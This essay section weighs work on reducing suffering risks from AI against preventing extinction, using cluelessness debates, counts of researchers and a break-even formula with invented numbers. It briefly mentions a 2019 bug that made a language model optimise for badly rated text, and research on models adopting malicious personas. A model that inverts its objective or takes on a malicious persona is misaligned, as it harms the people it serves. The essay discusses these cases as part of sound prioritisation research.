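Another danger is a near miss, in which an AI that almost shares human values does more harm than an indifferent one. An AI whose goal is to create as many happy minds as possible might fill the galaxy with suffering minds if its idea of happiness is mistaken. Ziegler and colleagues ran into a small-scale example at OpenAI in 2019, when a bug made a language model optimize for text that people rated badly. This was possible only because the model's training included information about what people disliked. The accident is evidence that such reversals can happen, but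 it involved a far weaker system than today's, so it doesn't show that they are likely in powerful AIs.

Whether alignment work reduces expected suffering depends on how often it produces near misses and how bad they are. Suppose an indifferent AI would cause 10 units of suffering on average, and an aligned one would cause 1. Suppose also that a research programme lowers the chance of an indifferent AI by ten percentage points. If nine of those points go to an aligned AI and one to a near miss, the programme increases expected suffering only if the near miss causes more than 91 units. If five points go to each, the threshold is 19 units.

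Gloor expects most near misses to contain no more suffering than a typical future with an unaligned AI, but thinks a few could be exceptionally bad. He thinks alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive for reducing suffering if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them. DiGiovanni thinks alignment work is unlikely to be robustly good for reducing suffering.

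Which alignment methods people use may matter more than how much alignment work they do. If an AI lets people correct it, they have a chance to catch a near miss before it does much damage. An early AI with a narrow task doesn't need a complete set of human values, so its designers have fewer ways to get those values slightly wrong. People who mainly want a very good future also have reasons to prefer these methods.

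### Is the worst easier to avoid than the best is to achieve?

DiGiovanni suggests that it may be possible to reduce suffering risks. If a very good future depends on ten independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is only 11%. A terrible future depends on fewer conditions, so preventing it might take less work. Researchers may be able to stop an AI from making threats or acting out of spite without solving all of alignment. Fewer people work on these tasks, so easy opportunities may remain.

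The argument relies too much on an outcome's simplicity to judge how easily people can prevent it. A human body needs many organs to stay alive, and the failure of one can kill it, which makes death easy to cause but does not make it easy to prevent. If an s-risk could happen in ten equally likely ways, a project that completely blocks one of them still leaves 90% of the risk.

The argument is stronger if most failures to reach utopia lead to mediocre or empty futures, because people may then need to rule out only a few unusual failures to avoid the worst. This is plausible for suffering caused by spite or threats, which require particular motives, but less so for suffering caused by indifference, which requires only cheap labour and buyers who don't ask how goods are made.

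Baumann mentions that s-risk reduction may be far less tractable than reducing suffering on a smaller scale, and that people may overestimate their control over the distant future. Work on s-risks from AI also requires a longer forecast than work on extinction from AI. Keeping control of the first very powerful systems may be enough to prevent extinction, but preventing a war between AIs may require predicting what those systems will want and whom they will meet after humans have lost control. The claim that the worst outcomes are easier to avoid is therefore a reason to look for neglected projects, but it can't replace evidence about a particular project.

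### Consequences nobody has thought of

Since writing the beginner's guide, DiGiovanni has argued for a much more pessimistic conclusion. In a series of posts from 2025, he claims that nobody who cares impartially about all consequences can justify choosing one action over another on that basis, because of what he calls unawareness. Someone who rolls a die knows the six possible results, but not which one will come up. Someone who tries to influence the next million years hasn't thought of many of the possibilities, and can describe the others only vaguely. For example, "AI takes control and settles space" covers futures ranging from nearly empty to terrible.

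DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, reduces the argument to three premises:

1. Preferring one action to another for its overall consequences requires some reason to expect that a perfectly informed and rational version of oneself would give it a higher expected value.
2. If one's understanding of the consequences is vague enough, there is no such reason in either direction.
3. Our understanding of the consequences of every action, across the whole universe, is that vague.

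The series *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) replaces each strategy's single expected value with a range, and argues that these ranges are too wide for the strategies to be compared. An AI safety project, for instance, looks good under some reasonable estimates and bad under others, and choosing between those estimates would be arbitrary. The problem affects estimates of how good a persistent state would be and of whether a project would make that state more likely.

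DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel out, because not knowing which is larger is no reason to think they are equal. Each time people discover an important new consideration, they should also change their view of what else they might be missing, and nothing guarantees that these changes balance. The history of thinking about s-risks gives this argument some support. Extinction prevention, alignment and wider moral concern all look clearly good at first, but each has a possible side effect large enough to make it harmful overall.

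DiGiovanni says that honesty, compassion and other values can still guide people when total consequences can't, so the argument doesn't show that nothing matters. The argument also gives no reason to prioritise preventing extinction over reducing s-risks, since both depend on the far future.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a post on the EA Forum, compares the worry to radical scepticism. If people held only the beliefs they could prove to a sceptic, they would have almost none. DiGiovanni's answer to people who find some actions obviously better is that nobody can directly see an action's total consequences. In everyday decisions, people understand the causes involved and have a record of success, but neither is true of the next million years. This difference is real, but it doesn't show where everyday ignorance becomes cluelessness.

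*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats unawareness as a shortage of time to think. A person may know the relevant facts without having worked out what follows from them. In this model, people can bound and estimate how much they are missing. The model fits overlooked implications better than undiscovered facts.

Elliott Thornley's essay on mixed actions, one of the entries in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), accepts ranges and argues that they still rule some actions out. Suppose there are two reasonable ways to estimate the value of three projects:

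| | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 0 |
| Project B | 0 | 10 |
| Project C | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 5 | 5 |

Nobody can say whether A is better than B, but flipping a coin between them is better than C on both estimates, so we can at least justify preferring the coin flip to C. A judge of that week's essay competition replied that being best on one estimate is very weak support for a project that looks terrible on another.

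Another entry, Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), objects to the rule that one action is better only if every reasonable estimate favours it. Under that rule, one contrary estimate out of a thousand has the same effect as 500. Vinding would measure how strongly the estimates favour an action. One formula divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by half their combined width. A result of 1 or more means the ranges don't overlap, except possibly at an endpoint. A judge's main worry was that nobody knows where the ranges end.

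A different response is to set aside the effects one is clueless about, which philosophers call bracketing. *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a pseudonymous essay (Impartial Partially, 2026), defends a version that ignores everyone for whom it is unclear which action is better and adds up the effects on everyone else. This could favour helping people alive today over reducing s-risks. But even a donation to prevent malaria may foreseeably benefit some people in the far future and harm others, so bracketing may not give a clear answer either.

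The competition attracted 76 essays. Aldred (2026), in *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, reports that the three judges saw promise in the winning essays but hadn't significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the judges, so the verdict isn't independent evidence that his argument withstood the critiques. The dispute is a good reason for someone choosing a project to distrust narrow estimates, and it matters most when the alternative is work with visible results in the near future.

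### How AI timelines change the choice

Targeted work aims to block a particular route to an s-risk, such as conflict between AIs, while broad work aims to improve something that affects many routes, such as political institutions or moral values. Targeted work changes fewer things, so it may be less likely to have unforeseen side effects, but it fails if the route it blocks was never likely. Broad work depends less on one prediction but usually takes longer.

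The expected date of very capable AI therefore matters. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave October 2032 as their median date for the first general AI system. A more sceptical person might think there is an 80% chance that general AI will arrive this century and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2050.

Here is how the difference could affect a choice, with invented figures for the share of an s-risk that a year of work removes, in millionths:

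| | General AI within ten years | General AI later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted work on AI systems | 20 | 5 |
| Broad work on values and institutions | 2 | 20 |

Targeted work is better than broad work if the chance of general AI within ten years is above about 45%. The Metaculus date implies a chance above 50%, which favours targeted work. The sceptic's figures imply a 40% chance by 2050, and therefore a lower chance by 2036, which favours broad work.

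The arrival of general AI may not make anything permanent. Broad work has more time to succeed if AI systems remain open to correction for another 20 years. But if general AI arrives next year, even targeted research may come too late to influence its design. A movement can also fund both kinds of work, since it doesn't have to plan for a single date.

### A range that includes harm

We can turn the three tests into an estimate by giving each one a probability. Suppose a project lowers an s-risk by 1% if it works as intended, raises it by 1% if it backfires, and otherwise has no effect. The last column of the table shows the product of the chance that the outcome is open, the chance that the change lasts, and the chance of helping minus the chance of harming.

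| Case | Outcome is open | Change lasts | Helps, if both hold | Harms, if both hold | Average share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 5% | 60% | 25% | 0.002% |
| Middle | 30% | 20% | 60% | 25% | 0.021% |
| Strong | 60% | 50% | 60% | 25% | 0.105% |
| Strong but misdirected | 60% | 50% | 30% | 55% | −0.075% |

A misdirected project does the most damage when it changes something important and the change lasts. Combining the most pessimistic estimate of every factor therefore doesn't give the worst result, because a small or brief effect also limits the harm. The longer a project's effects would last, the more important it is to know whether they would reduce suffering or increase it.

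If the four cases have probabilities of 40%, 35%, 10% and 15%, the project has a 4.5% chance of lowering the risk, a 3.8% chance of raising it, and a 92% chance of doing nothing. On average, it lowers the risk by about 0.007%. If ten percentage points are moved from the weak case to the misdirected one, the project instead raises the risk by about 0.0004% on average.

Someone who can't choose between those two sets of probabilities has a range from −0.0004% to 0.007%. If they give each set equal weight, the average is about 0.0035%, so the project has a higher expected value than doing nothing. DiGiovanni would suspend judgement because the range includes zero. Vinding's formula gives about 0.9, which is strong but not complete support. If it is also reasonable to move another ten points to the misdirected case, the bottom of the range falls to −0.008% and the formula gives slightly less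 than zero.

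## Counting who already works on suffering risks

People tend to take the best opportunities first, so an extra year of work usually achieves more in a small field than in a large one. How much more depends on how quickly returns diminish.

### The logarithmic model

A simple model of diminishing returns assumes that every doubling of effort achieves the same amount. Going from 50 researchers to 100 then does as much good as going from 5,000 to 10,000. In this model, *R* researchers achieve *k* ln *R*, where ln is the natural logarithm and *k* measures how well the problem responds to effort. One more researcher adds about *k*/*R*, so the gain is proportional to the share that person adds to the field:

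| Researchers already at work | Share added by one more | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 0.02*k* |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.0002*k* |

The extra researcher does a hundred times as much good in the small field only if *k* is the same for both problems. If each doubling prevents ten times as much harm in the large field as in the small one, the researcher does only ten times as much good in the small field.

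The model fails for very small fields. It implies that the first researcher achieves an infinite amount. But someone working alone, with nobody to check their ideas or train newcomers, may achieve almost nothing, and the tenth researcher could then contribute more than the second. A field can also be small because capable people have looked at the problem and found nothing that works. In that case *k* is close to zero, and the small number of researchers is a reason not to join them.

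A funder can also count the size of the field twice. If it has directly estimated that the next year of work would remove 0.007% of a risk, that figure should already reflect how many people work on the risk, so raising it because the field is small would be a mistake.

### The dedicated organisations

In September 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on reducing s-risks, and it hasn't revised the figure since. Many of the people now doing this work are at two organisations.

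The larger is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity that concentrates on s-risks from AI. In 2026, its *Team* page lists nine staff, six of them researchers, and four research affiliates. Eight people held its summer research fellowships that year, up from four in 2025. Its *Budget* for 2024 put spending at $2.9 million in the median case, excluding its grantmaking fund. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* asked for $400,000 towards the 2026 budget to hire up to four researchers and a community coordinator.

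The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) had seven people in late 2025, but many worked part-time, so it estimated its staff at about five full-time equivalents. Its *Team* page still lists seven people in 2026, including a consultant and a PhD student. The organisation used to spend about $125,000 a year and expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026. The 2026 figure is only $40,000 per full-time equivalent, partly because one co-founder doesn't need a regular salary. The organisation therefore looks smaller when measured by money than by people.

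Together, the two organisations have 20 people, not counting fellows and advisers. If the affiliates work half-time and each fellow stays for three months, their work comes to about 18 full-time equivalents. Independent researchers and people living on grants might add another ten, though this is a guess. The total of about 28 is consistent with the older estimate of fewer than 50.

A field this small depends heavily on individuals. The executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) stepped down in January 2025, and its research director left in August. CLR admits that departures in 2024 and 2025 significantly affected its work on building a research community. A few people also do much of the field's writing. DiGiovanni leads research on one of CLR's main topics, while Baumann, Vinding and Knutsson all work for the Center for Reducing Suffering. Baumann is also a trustee of CLR,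 and Tomasik advises both organisations. Agreement among these writers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four or five unconnected groups would be.

### Funders and neighbouring fields

The main funder with an interest in s-risks is Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry, it gave about $30 million in grants in 2025. Its work covers conflict involving AI, misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and AI welfare, and its past grantees include the Center on Long-Term Risk. On Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* page, written for job seekers, the nonprofit also lists animal welfare and says it has a team of 14 and deploys up to $100 million a year in grants and investments. Only part of this money goes to work that s-risk researchers would consider part of their field.

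Macroscopic Ventures also committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems, people and organisations can cooperate. The foundation lists a team of 11, and its first chief executive starts in October 2026 (*CAIF Appoints First CEO*, 2026). In 2024 it awarded new grants worth £657,000 and chose 16 PhD fellows from 150 applicants (Tilli, *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, 2025). Its stated aim is to make advanced AI more cooperative for everyone's benefit, a much broader goal than preventing s-risks.

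AI safety is a far larger field. The UK government's AI Security Institute has grown from dozens of staff to hundreds, so it alone employs at least ten times as many people as the two s-risk organisations combined. Open Philanthropy's listed grants for AI risks include $3.0 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI, from February 2025, and $5.4 million for an AI governance programme at Oxford. The first grant roughly equals the two s-risk organisations' combined annual spending, if the Center on Long-Term Risk still spends what it planned for 2024.

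AI welfare research, the study of whether AI systems can be harmed and how people should treat them, is probably closer in size to s-risk research. Rethink Priorities (2025) describes digital minds as an emerging field. The organisation arranged for a centre at New York University to host a workshop with experts from major AI companies, universities and research nonprofits, to help develop a model for assessing whether AI systems are conscious.

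For a donor, the size of the field matters less than what would happen without the donation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's $400,000 fundraising target and the $200,000 that the Center for Reducing Suffering sought in its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* add up to 2% of what Macroscopic Ventures gave away in 2025. If a foundation would have filled either gap, a private donation mostly saves the foundation money. But gaps don't always get filled, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page records that a funding shortfall forced a much smaller budget in 2023. The Center for Reducing Suffering relies entirely on individual donors, so a private gift there is less likely to replace a foundation's money.

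### Partial credit for indirect work

Many people reduce s-risks while pursuing other aims. Counting all of them in full would overstate the effort going into the problem, and leaving them all out would understate it.

Returns diminish because other people have already taken the best opportunities. A year of someone else's work should therefore count to the extent that it replaces work an s-risk group would otherwise do. A researcher who spends a quarter of her time on bargaining between AI systems counts as a quarter of a person. A diplomat who prevents a war may lower s-risks more than the researcher does, but he counts for almost nothing here because the s-risk researchers' projects still need to be done. His success belongs in the estimate of how likely s-risks are.

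By this rule, most AI safety research counts only a little as work on suffering risks. 80,000 Hours considers only some of it directly relevant, mainly research on how AI systems interact with each other or with people, and on preventing mistakes in their design or operation from having extremely bad results.

The table applies three levels of credit. The 1,500 people in AI safety, the 50 in AI welfare and all the percentages are assumptions.

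| Group | People | Low credit | Middle credit | High credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated s-risk work | 28 | 28 (100%) | 28 (100%) | 28 (100%) |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | 12 | 3 (25%) | 6 (50%) | 12 (100%) |
| AI welfare | 50 | 5 (10%) | 10 (20%) | 25 (50%) |
| AI safety | 1,500 | 15 (1%) | 45 (3%) | 150 (10%) |
| Total | | 51 | 89 | 215 |

If only dedicated work counts, one more person would increase s-risk work by a percentage about 54 times as large as the increase they would bring to AI safety. If related work gets partial credit, that factor falls to 29, 17 or 7, depending on how much credit it gets. S-risks look neglected in every case, but the factor depends mostly on how much AI safety work counts as s-risk work. Doubling the number of dedicated researchers would raise the middle estimate of total s-risk work by about a third, while giving AI safety 10% credit instead of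 3% would more than double it.

Counting researchers by topic is more useful than counting everyone who uses the label "s-risks". The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how language models come to adopt malicious personas, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since published follow-up work. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) lists research on improving the character of AI systems among its plans for 2026. A new researcher who studies AI personas therefore joins a much larger group than one who studies safe Pareto improvements, although both might say they work on s-risks.

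Counts of dedicated staff leave out some people with relevant training. The Center on Long-Term Risk had 57 summer fellows from 2020 to 2025, and only three of them are among its nine current staff. One former fellow, Lewis Hammond, is research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Others went to organisations such as Redwood Research and Rethink Priorities, according to an appeal to donors (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023). They may still spend part of their time on s-risks, or could return to the subject if a good opportunity came up.

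### People who will work on it later

Baumann points out that if many people will work on s-risks later, the problem is less neglected than it looks today. Suppose 100 people work on an s-risk for ten years, after which a lock-in decides the outcome. The total effort is 1,000 years of work, and one more year adds 0.1%. If there is no lock-in at that point and another 10,000 people work on the problem for 20 years, the total rises to 201,000 years, and an extra year today adds only about 0.0005%.

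Someone who gives each case a 50% chance should average the gains, which comes to about 0.05%. Averaging the two totals first would give 101,000 years and a gain of 0.001%, about 50 times too low. Nearly all the expected benefit of working now comes from the case in which nobody arrives to help later. Even if that case has only a 10% chance, it accounts for more than 95% of the benefit. An s-risk may also be more likely in that case, which would make early work even more valuable, provided its effects last.

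People will work on a suffering risk later only if they care about preventing it. Baumann distinguishes futures that are bad for everyone from those that seem bad only to a minority who care strongly about animals or artificial minds. His example of the first is a Malthusian future, in which the population grows until most people have barely enough to live on. People have selfish reasons to prevent that future and some conflicts between AIs, and funding for work on AI conflict is already available. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners offer up to $10 million for research on the risks of large numbers of AI agents interacting. The research may not cover threats to torture digital minds, but some of it could help prevent the conflicts in which such threats arise.

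I expect suffering among digital workers to stay neglected for longer than conflict between AIs, because most people will have little reason to investigate it if these minds can't complain and their work is cheap. The same indifference could lead later generations to undo whatever people achieve now.

Later generations will know more about which dangers are real and may have much better tools, but neither will help if a permanent regime or an AI with a fixed goal is already in control. Someone who expects such a lock-in within ten years should count mainly people who are working now or could start soon. Someone who expects no lock-in for a century should give far more weight to later researchers, and may do more good by helping to train them.

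### Same views, different jobs

As of 2026, 80,000 Hours lists s-risks among its "emerging priorities", alongside the moral status of digital minds and space governance. Its "core problems" include loss of control over AI, engineered pandemics, factory farming, global health and climate change. Global health and climate change attract far more people and money than s-risks do, so neglectedness alone can't explain the list. The list is also general advice for a large readership, so two readers who agree with all of it may still have reason to choose different jobs.

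Suppose Maya and Tom have the same values and expectations about the future. They agree on how to measure the good each of them would do in a year:

| | S-risk research | Pandemic prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Maya, an AI researcher | 10 | 12 |
| Tom, a biologist | 2 | 9 |

If there is one vacancy in each field, Maya should take the s-risk job, even though she would do more good in pandemic prevention. She and Tom would then achieve 19 units together, compared with 14 if they swapped. She has a comparative advantage in s-risk research because she gives up little by doing it, while Tom would give up most of what he can achieve. If pandemic prevention has room for both, they should both work there and achieve 21 units. Comparative advantage therefore depends on which jobs exist and who else could do them, as well as on skill.

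Gloor has argued that AI alignment researchers may be better placed to reduce s-risks than many of the people who first took up the subject. Most of those early researchers, himself included, chose it because, given their values, the possible scale of the suffering outweighed other concerns. They did so before they knew whether the risks were likely or whether anyone could reduce them, so they were selected for motivation. But many of the most promising projects involve designing and training advanced AI, which alignment researchers know more about. Gloor means only those alignment researchers who think about how the future might unfold and how their work could influence it.

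His description of the early field fits the Center on Long-Term Risk less well now that four of its nine staff do empirical research on AI. An outside alignment researcher therefore probably has less of an advantage than before, though four people can't cover many topics.

Alignment researchers can act on Gloor's argument without changing jobs. He suggests that some could spend part of their time on s-risks, or watch for opportunities as it becomes clearer how advanced AI will work. Either is a much smaller commitment than a career change, so it can make sense even for someone who would do more good by staying in alignment. But it requires some interest in the subject, and a researcher in the middle of an important project might do less good overall by dividing their attention.

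## Combining the judgements in a worked example

Maya and Tom already knew how much good they would do in each job. Someone starting from scratch has to work this out from their values and from estimates of likelihood, size, tractability and neglectedness. A short formula combines these to give the break-even weight, which is the weight on suffering at which s-risk work and preventing extinction are equally valuable. People who give suffering more weight than that should prefer s-risk work.

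### Deriving the break-even weight

Suppose a funder has one unit of resources. Spending it on reducing s-risks lowers the chance of an s-risk by *a*, and spending it on preventing extinction lowers the chance of extinction by *b*. The s-risk would contain *S* units of suffering. If humanity survives, the future contains *H* units of happiness and, on average, *T* units of suffering, including any from the s-risk. The weight on suffering is *w*, and the value of happiness in new lives is *v*, from 0 (none) to 1 (full value).

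S-risk work prevents *a* × *S* units of expected suffering, so it is worth *waS*. Preventing extinction raises the probability of both the good and the bad that a surviving humanity would do, so it is worth *b*(*vH* − *wT*). The *wT* term is subtracted because, as *Conflicting effects of existential risk mitigation* explains, a project that lowers only the risk of human extinction also lengthens the time in which humans could cause astronomical suffering.

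The break-even weight makes the two values equal:

1. *waS* = *b*(*vH* − *wT*)
2. *waS* + *wbT* = *bvH*
3. *w* = *bvH* / (*aS* + *bT*)

Dividing the top and bottom by *b* gives a simpler version, *w* = *vH* / (*rS* + *T*). Here *r* is *a*/*b*, the reduction in the chance of an s-risk divided by the reduction in the chance of extinction from spending the same money. Because *a* and *b* affect the break-even weight only through this ratio, the weight would stay the same if both problems turned out to be a thousand times harder, although a third option, such as malaria prevention, might then be better than either.

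If s-risk work achieves nothing, *r* is 0 and the break-even weight is *vH*/*T*. At that weight, the happiness and suffering of a surviving humanity cancel out. The N-ratio and E-ratio from *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* would put the switch at the same weight, because Althaus's simple framework leaves out tractability and neglectedness. Whenever s-risk work achieves something, the break-even weight is lower, so people can think survival is good and still prefer to work on s-risks. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* points out that being confident that survival is good isn't enough to set priorities, because survival's importance relative to other aims may depend on how good it is.

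Writers on s-risks call a view downside-focused if in practice it recommends preventing bad futures, and upside-focused if it recommends securing very good ones. The formula shows why these labels depend on facts as well as values. A person with a weight of 5 is downside-focused if the break-even weight is 1 and upside-focused if the break-even weight is 50.

### Three cases with invented numbers

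All the numbers in this example are invented and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Input | Value | Grounds for judging it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of new happy lives, *v* | 1 | Valuing the main alternative, preventing human extinction |
| Happiness if humanity survives, *H* | 100 | Valuing the main alternative, preventing human extinction |
| Chance of extinction | 10% | Valuing the main alternative, preventing human extinction |
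| Suffering in the s-risk, *S* | 100 | Estimating how likely and how large suffering risks are |
| Chance of the s-risk if humanity survives | 1% or 0.01% | Estimating how likely and how large suffering risks are |
| Expected suffering if humanity survives, *T* | 1 + 100 × the chance of the s-risk | Checking whether the worst outcomes should get the most attention |
| Share of a risk that 1% more money removes | 0.01% for both | Judging whether suffering risks can be reduced |
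| Money already spent | $10 million on s-risks, $1 billion on extinction | Counting who already works on suffering risks |

The reader compares the result with their own weight for suffering, which depends on the arguments in "Setting the weight of suffering against happiness". The 1 in *T* stands for ordinary suffering, which a surviving humanity would experience even if no s-risk occurred.

The example assumes equal proportional returns, so 1% more money removes the same share of either risk. One reason to start there is an argument Cotton-Barratt recalls in *Areas of endeavour* that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefits of working on it should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the value of extra resources by definition,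 but that treating tractability as constant while resources grow is a further claim about the world.

If the funder has $1 million to add and the s-risk has a 1% chance, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The money increases s-risk spending by 10%, which removes 0.1% of a 1% risk. So *a* is 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.
2. It would increase spending on extinction by 0.1%, which removes 0.001% of a 10% risk. So *b* is 0.000001, or 1 in a million.
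3. Expected suffering if humanity survives, *T*, is 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2.
4. The top of the formula, *bvH*, is 0.000001 × 1 × 100 = 0.0001.
5. The bottom, *aS* + *bT*, is 0.001 + 0.000002 = 0.001002.
6. The break-even weight is 0.0001 / 0.001002, or about 0.1.

A classical utilitarian, whose weight is 1, should therefore choose s-risk work. It is worth 0.001 units to them, about ten times as much as the 0.000098 units from preventing extinction.

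The next table repeats the calculation for a much less likely s-risk, and then for one that is also ten times harder to reduce.

| | 1% chance | 0.01% chance | 0.01% chance, one-tenth the tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| *b* | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| *r* | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| *T* | 2 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| *rS* + *T* | 1,002 | 11.01 | 2.01 |
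| Break-even weight | 0.1 | 9.1 | 50 |

The classical utilitarian should now prefer preventing extinction in the second and third cases. Someone with a weight of 20 should prefer s-risk work in the first two and preventing extinction in the third.

If new happy lives have no value, *v* and the break-even weight are both 0, so any positive weight on suffering favours s-risk work. This result depends partly on leaving out the people whom extinction would kill. If *H* stands for the 100 trillion lives of a million-year future, the years that people alive today would lose are worth about 1/32,000 as much, or 0.003 units. Including those years raises the break-even weight from 0 to only about 0.0003.

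The example also leaves out the 10% chance that extinction prevents the s-risk anyway, and it treats returns as proportional even for a 10% increase in spending. Including that chance raises the break-even weight in the second case from 9.1 to 10. Correcting only the assumption about returns raises it from 9.1 to 9.5.

### How large a difference has to be

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores problems on scale, solvability and neglectedness, and adds the scores. Two extra points mean that work on a problem is ten times as effective. The organisation is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two problems are at least four points apart, a hundredfold difference in effectiveness.

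By that standard, the first two cases are both close calls for a classical utilitarian, because each option is about ten times as good as the other in one of them. In the second case, one option is at least 100 times as good as the other only for people with a weight below 0.1, which favours preventing extinction, or above 90, which favours s-risk work. Most people who accept finite weights probably fall in between. A factor of ten is still a reason to choose one option, but modest errors in two or three inputs could cancel it.

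### Changing one input at a time

The following table starts from the second case, where the break-even weight is 9.1, and makes one input ten times smaller or larger.

| Input and starting value | Break-even weight at one-tenth | Break-even weight at ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the s-risk, 0.01% | 50 | 1.0 |
| Suffering in the s-risk, 100 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Tractability of s-risks relative to extinction, 1 | 50 | 1.0 |
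| Spending on extinction, $1 billion | 50 | 1.0 |
| Chance of extinction, 10% | 1.0 | 33 (at 50%) |
| Happiness if humanity survives, 100 | 0.9 | 91 |
| Value of new happy lives, 1 | 0.9 | Not possible |
| Ordinary suffering, 1 | 9.9 | 5.0 |

Someone with a weight of 3 prefers preventing extinction at the starting values, but changing any input except ordinary suffering reverses their choice. Someone with a weight of 30 prefers s-risk work at the starting values, and changing any input except ordinary suffering and the value of new lives can reverse that. Ordinary suffering has little effect on the choice because even ten units of it are small compared with 100 units of happiness.

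The first two rows have the same break-even weight because the formula multiplies the s-risk's probability by its size, so an s-risk that is ten times less likely but ten times larger gives the same result. For a classical utilitarian, the choice switches when the 100-unit s-risk has a probability of about 0.1%. This matches the lower bound that Rozas attributes to Baumann, but only by coincidence, since the value of *H* is invented and a different value would have moved the switch.

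Relative tractability is especially hard to put bounds on. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to errors in back-of-the-envelope estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness, discusses a rule of thumb that most problems are within a factor of 100 of each other in tractability. In the logarithmic model, a problem ten times harder than normal needs ten doublings of resources, about a thousandfold increase, to make the progress that one doubling normally makes. Few solvable problems seem harder than that.

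In the second case, making s-risks 100 times less tractable than extinction raises the break-even weight to 90. But according to the guide, the rule can fail when people today can predictably affect only a tiny part of a problem. One of its examples is animal suffering after very advanced AI arrives. The rule also can't help if the work backfires, because *a* is then negative and s-risk work is worse than doing nothing at any positive weight.

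### Inputs that move together

Changing inputs separately can exaggerate how much the answer depends on them. The guide recommends asking which worldviews would raise or lower several inputs together. Someone who comes to believe that digital minds are possible might expect ten times as much happiness in good futures and ten times as much suffering in bad ones. Changing only *H* raises the break-even weight from 9.1 to 91, and changing only *S* lowers it to 1. Changing both gives 9.9, so the new belief hardly affects the choice.

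In *AMA Tobias Baumann Center for Reducing Suffering*, an online question-and-answer session, one participant wrote that most suffering-focused effective altruists they knew agreed about the facts. According to the participant, these include a small chance of a future highly optimised for happiness, which dominates expected value on many moral views. In the second case, adding a 1% chance of a future with 10,000 units of happiness increases *H* by 100 and doubles the break-even weight to 18. If the participant is right, these people mainly disagree with other longtermists over *w* and *v*. But the three cases show that people with identical values could also disagree because one thinks an s-risk has a 1% chance and another thinks 0.01%.

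Someone who is unsure which of those probabilities is right should average the probabilities, not the break-even weights. If each is equally likely to be right, the average probability is 0.505%, which gives a break-even weight of 0.2. Averaging the break-even weights of 0.1 and 9.1 would instead give 4.6, which would lead someone with a weight of 2 to make the wrong choice.

Using average inputs can also be a mistake. Suppose the world is equally likely to be hostile or cooperative. In a hostile world, the s-risk has a 1% chance of happening but is ten times less tractable than extinction. In a cooperative world, it has a 0.01% chance and is as tractable as extinction. Multiplying the average probability by the average tractability gives a break-even weight of 0.36, so a classical utilitarian would choose s-risk work. But this overstates what s-risk work achieves on average, because s-risks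 are harder to reduce in the world where they are more likely. The correct method is to multiply probability by tractability within each world and then average the results. This gives a break-even weight of 1.8, so a classical utilitarian would work on preventing extinction instead.

### Which research is worth paying for

Research is useful to a funder if it could change their choice and if choosing wrongly would cost a lot. Suppose a classical utilitarian thinks the s-risk is equally likely to have a 1% or a 0.01% chance. These are the gains from $1 million, in millionths of a unit:

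| | 1% chance | 0.01% chance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-risk work | 1,000 | 10 | 505 |
| Preventing extinction | 98 | 99 | 98.5 |
| Best choice if the probability is known | 1,000 | 99 | 549.5 |

Without research, the funder should choose s-risk work and expect to gain 505. Learning the true probability would raise the expected gain to 549.5, so the research is worth up to about 8% of the budget. It isn't worth more because the funder loses little by choosing s-risk work when the risk is low.

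Now suppose the funder knows the probability is 1% but not whether the project works. The project has a 50% chance of gaining 1,000 and a 50% chance of backfiring and losing 500, for an average gain of 250. A study that revealed whether the project would backfire would raise the expected gain to 549, because the funder could switch to preventing extinction if it would. The study would be worth up to 54% of the budget.

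With these numbers, the most valuable research is on whether particular s-risk projects help or harm. Real studies won't give certain answers, so they are worth less than these figures imply. Better estimates of probability and tractability are most useful to people whose weight is near break-even. Hardly anyone needs a better estimate of ordinary suffering to make this choice.

*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* also recommends checking a result against a very different kind of estimate. For example, a funder could describe what a new team would produce in three years and compare that directly with what a team working on extinction would produce. This check is useful because a calculation like this one can simply turn its author's opinions into numbers.

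### What the formula leaves out

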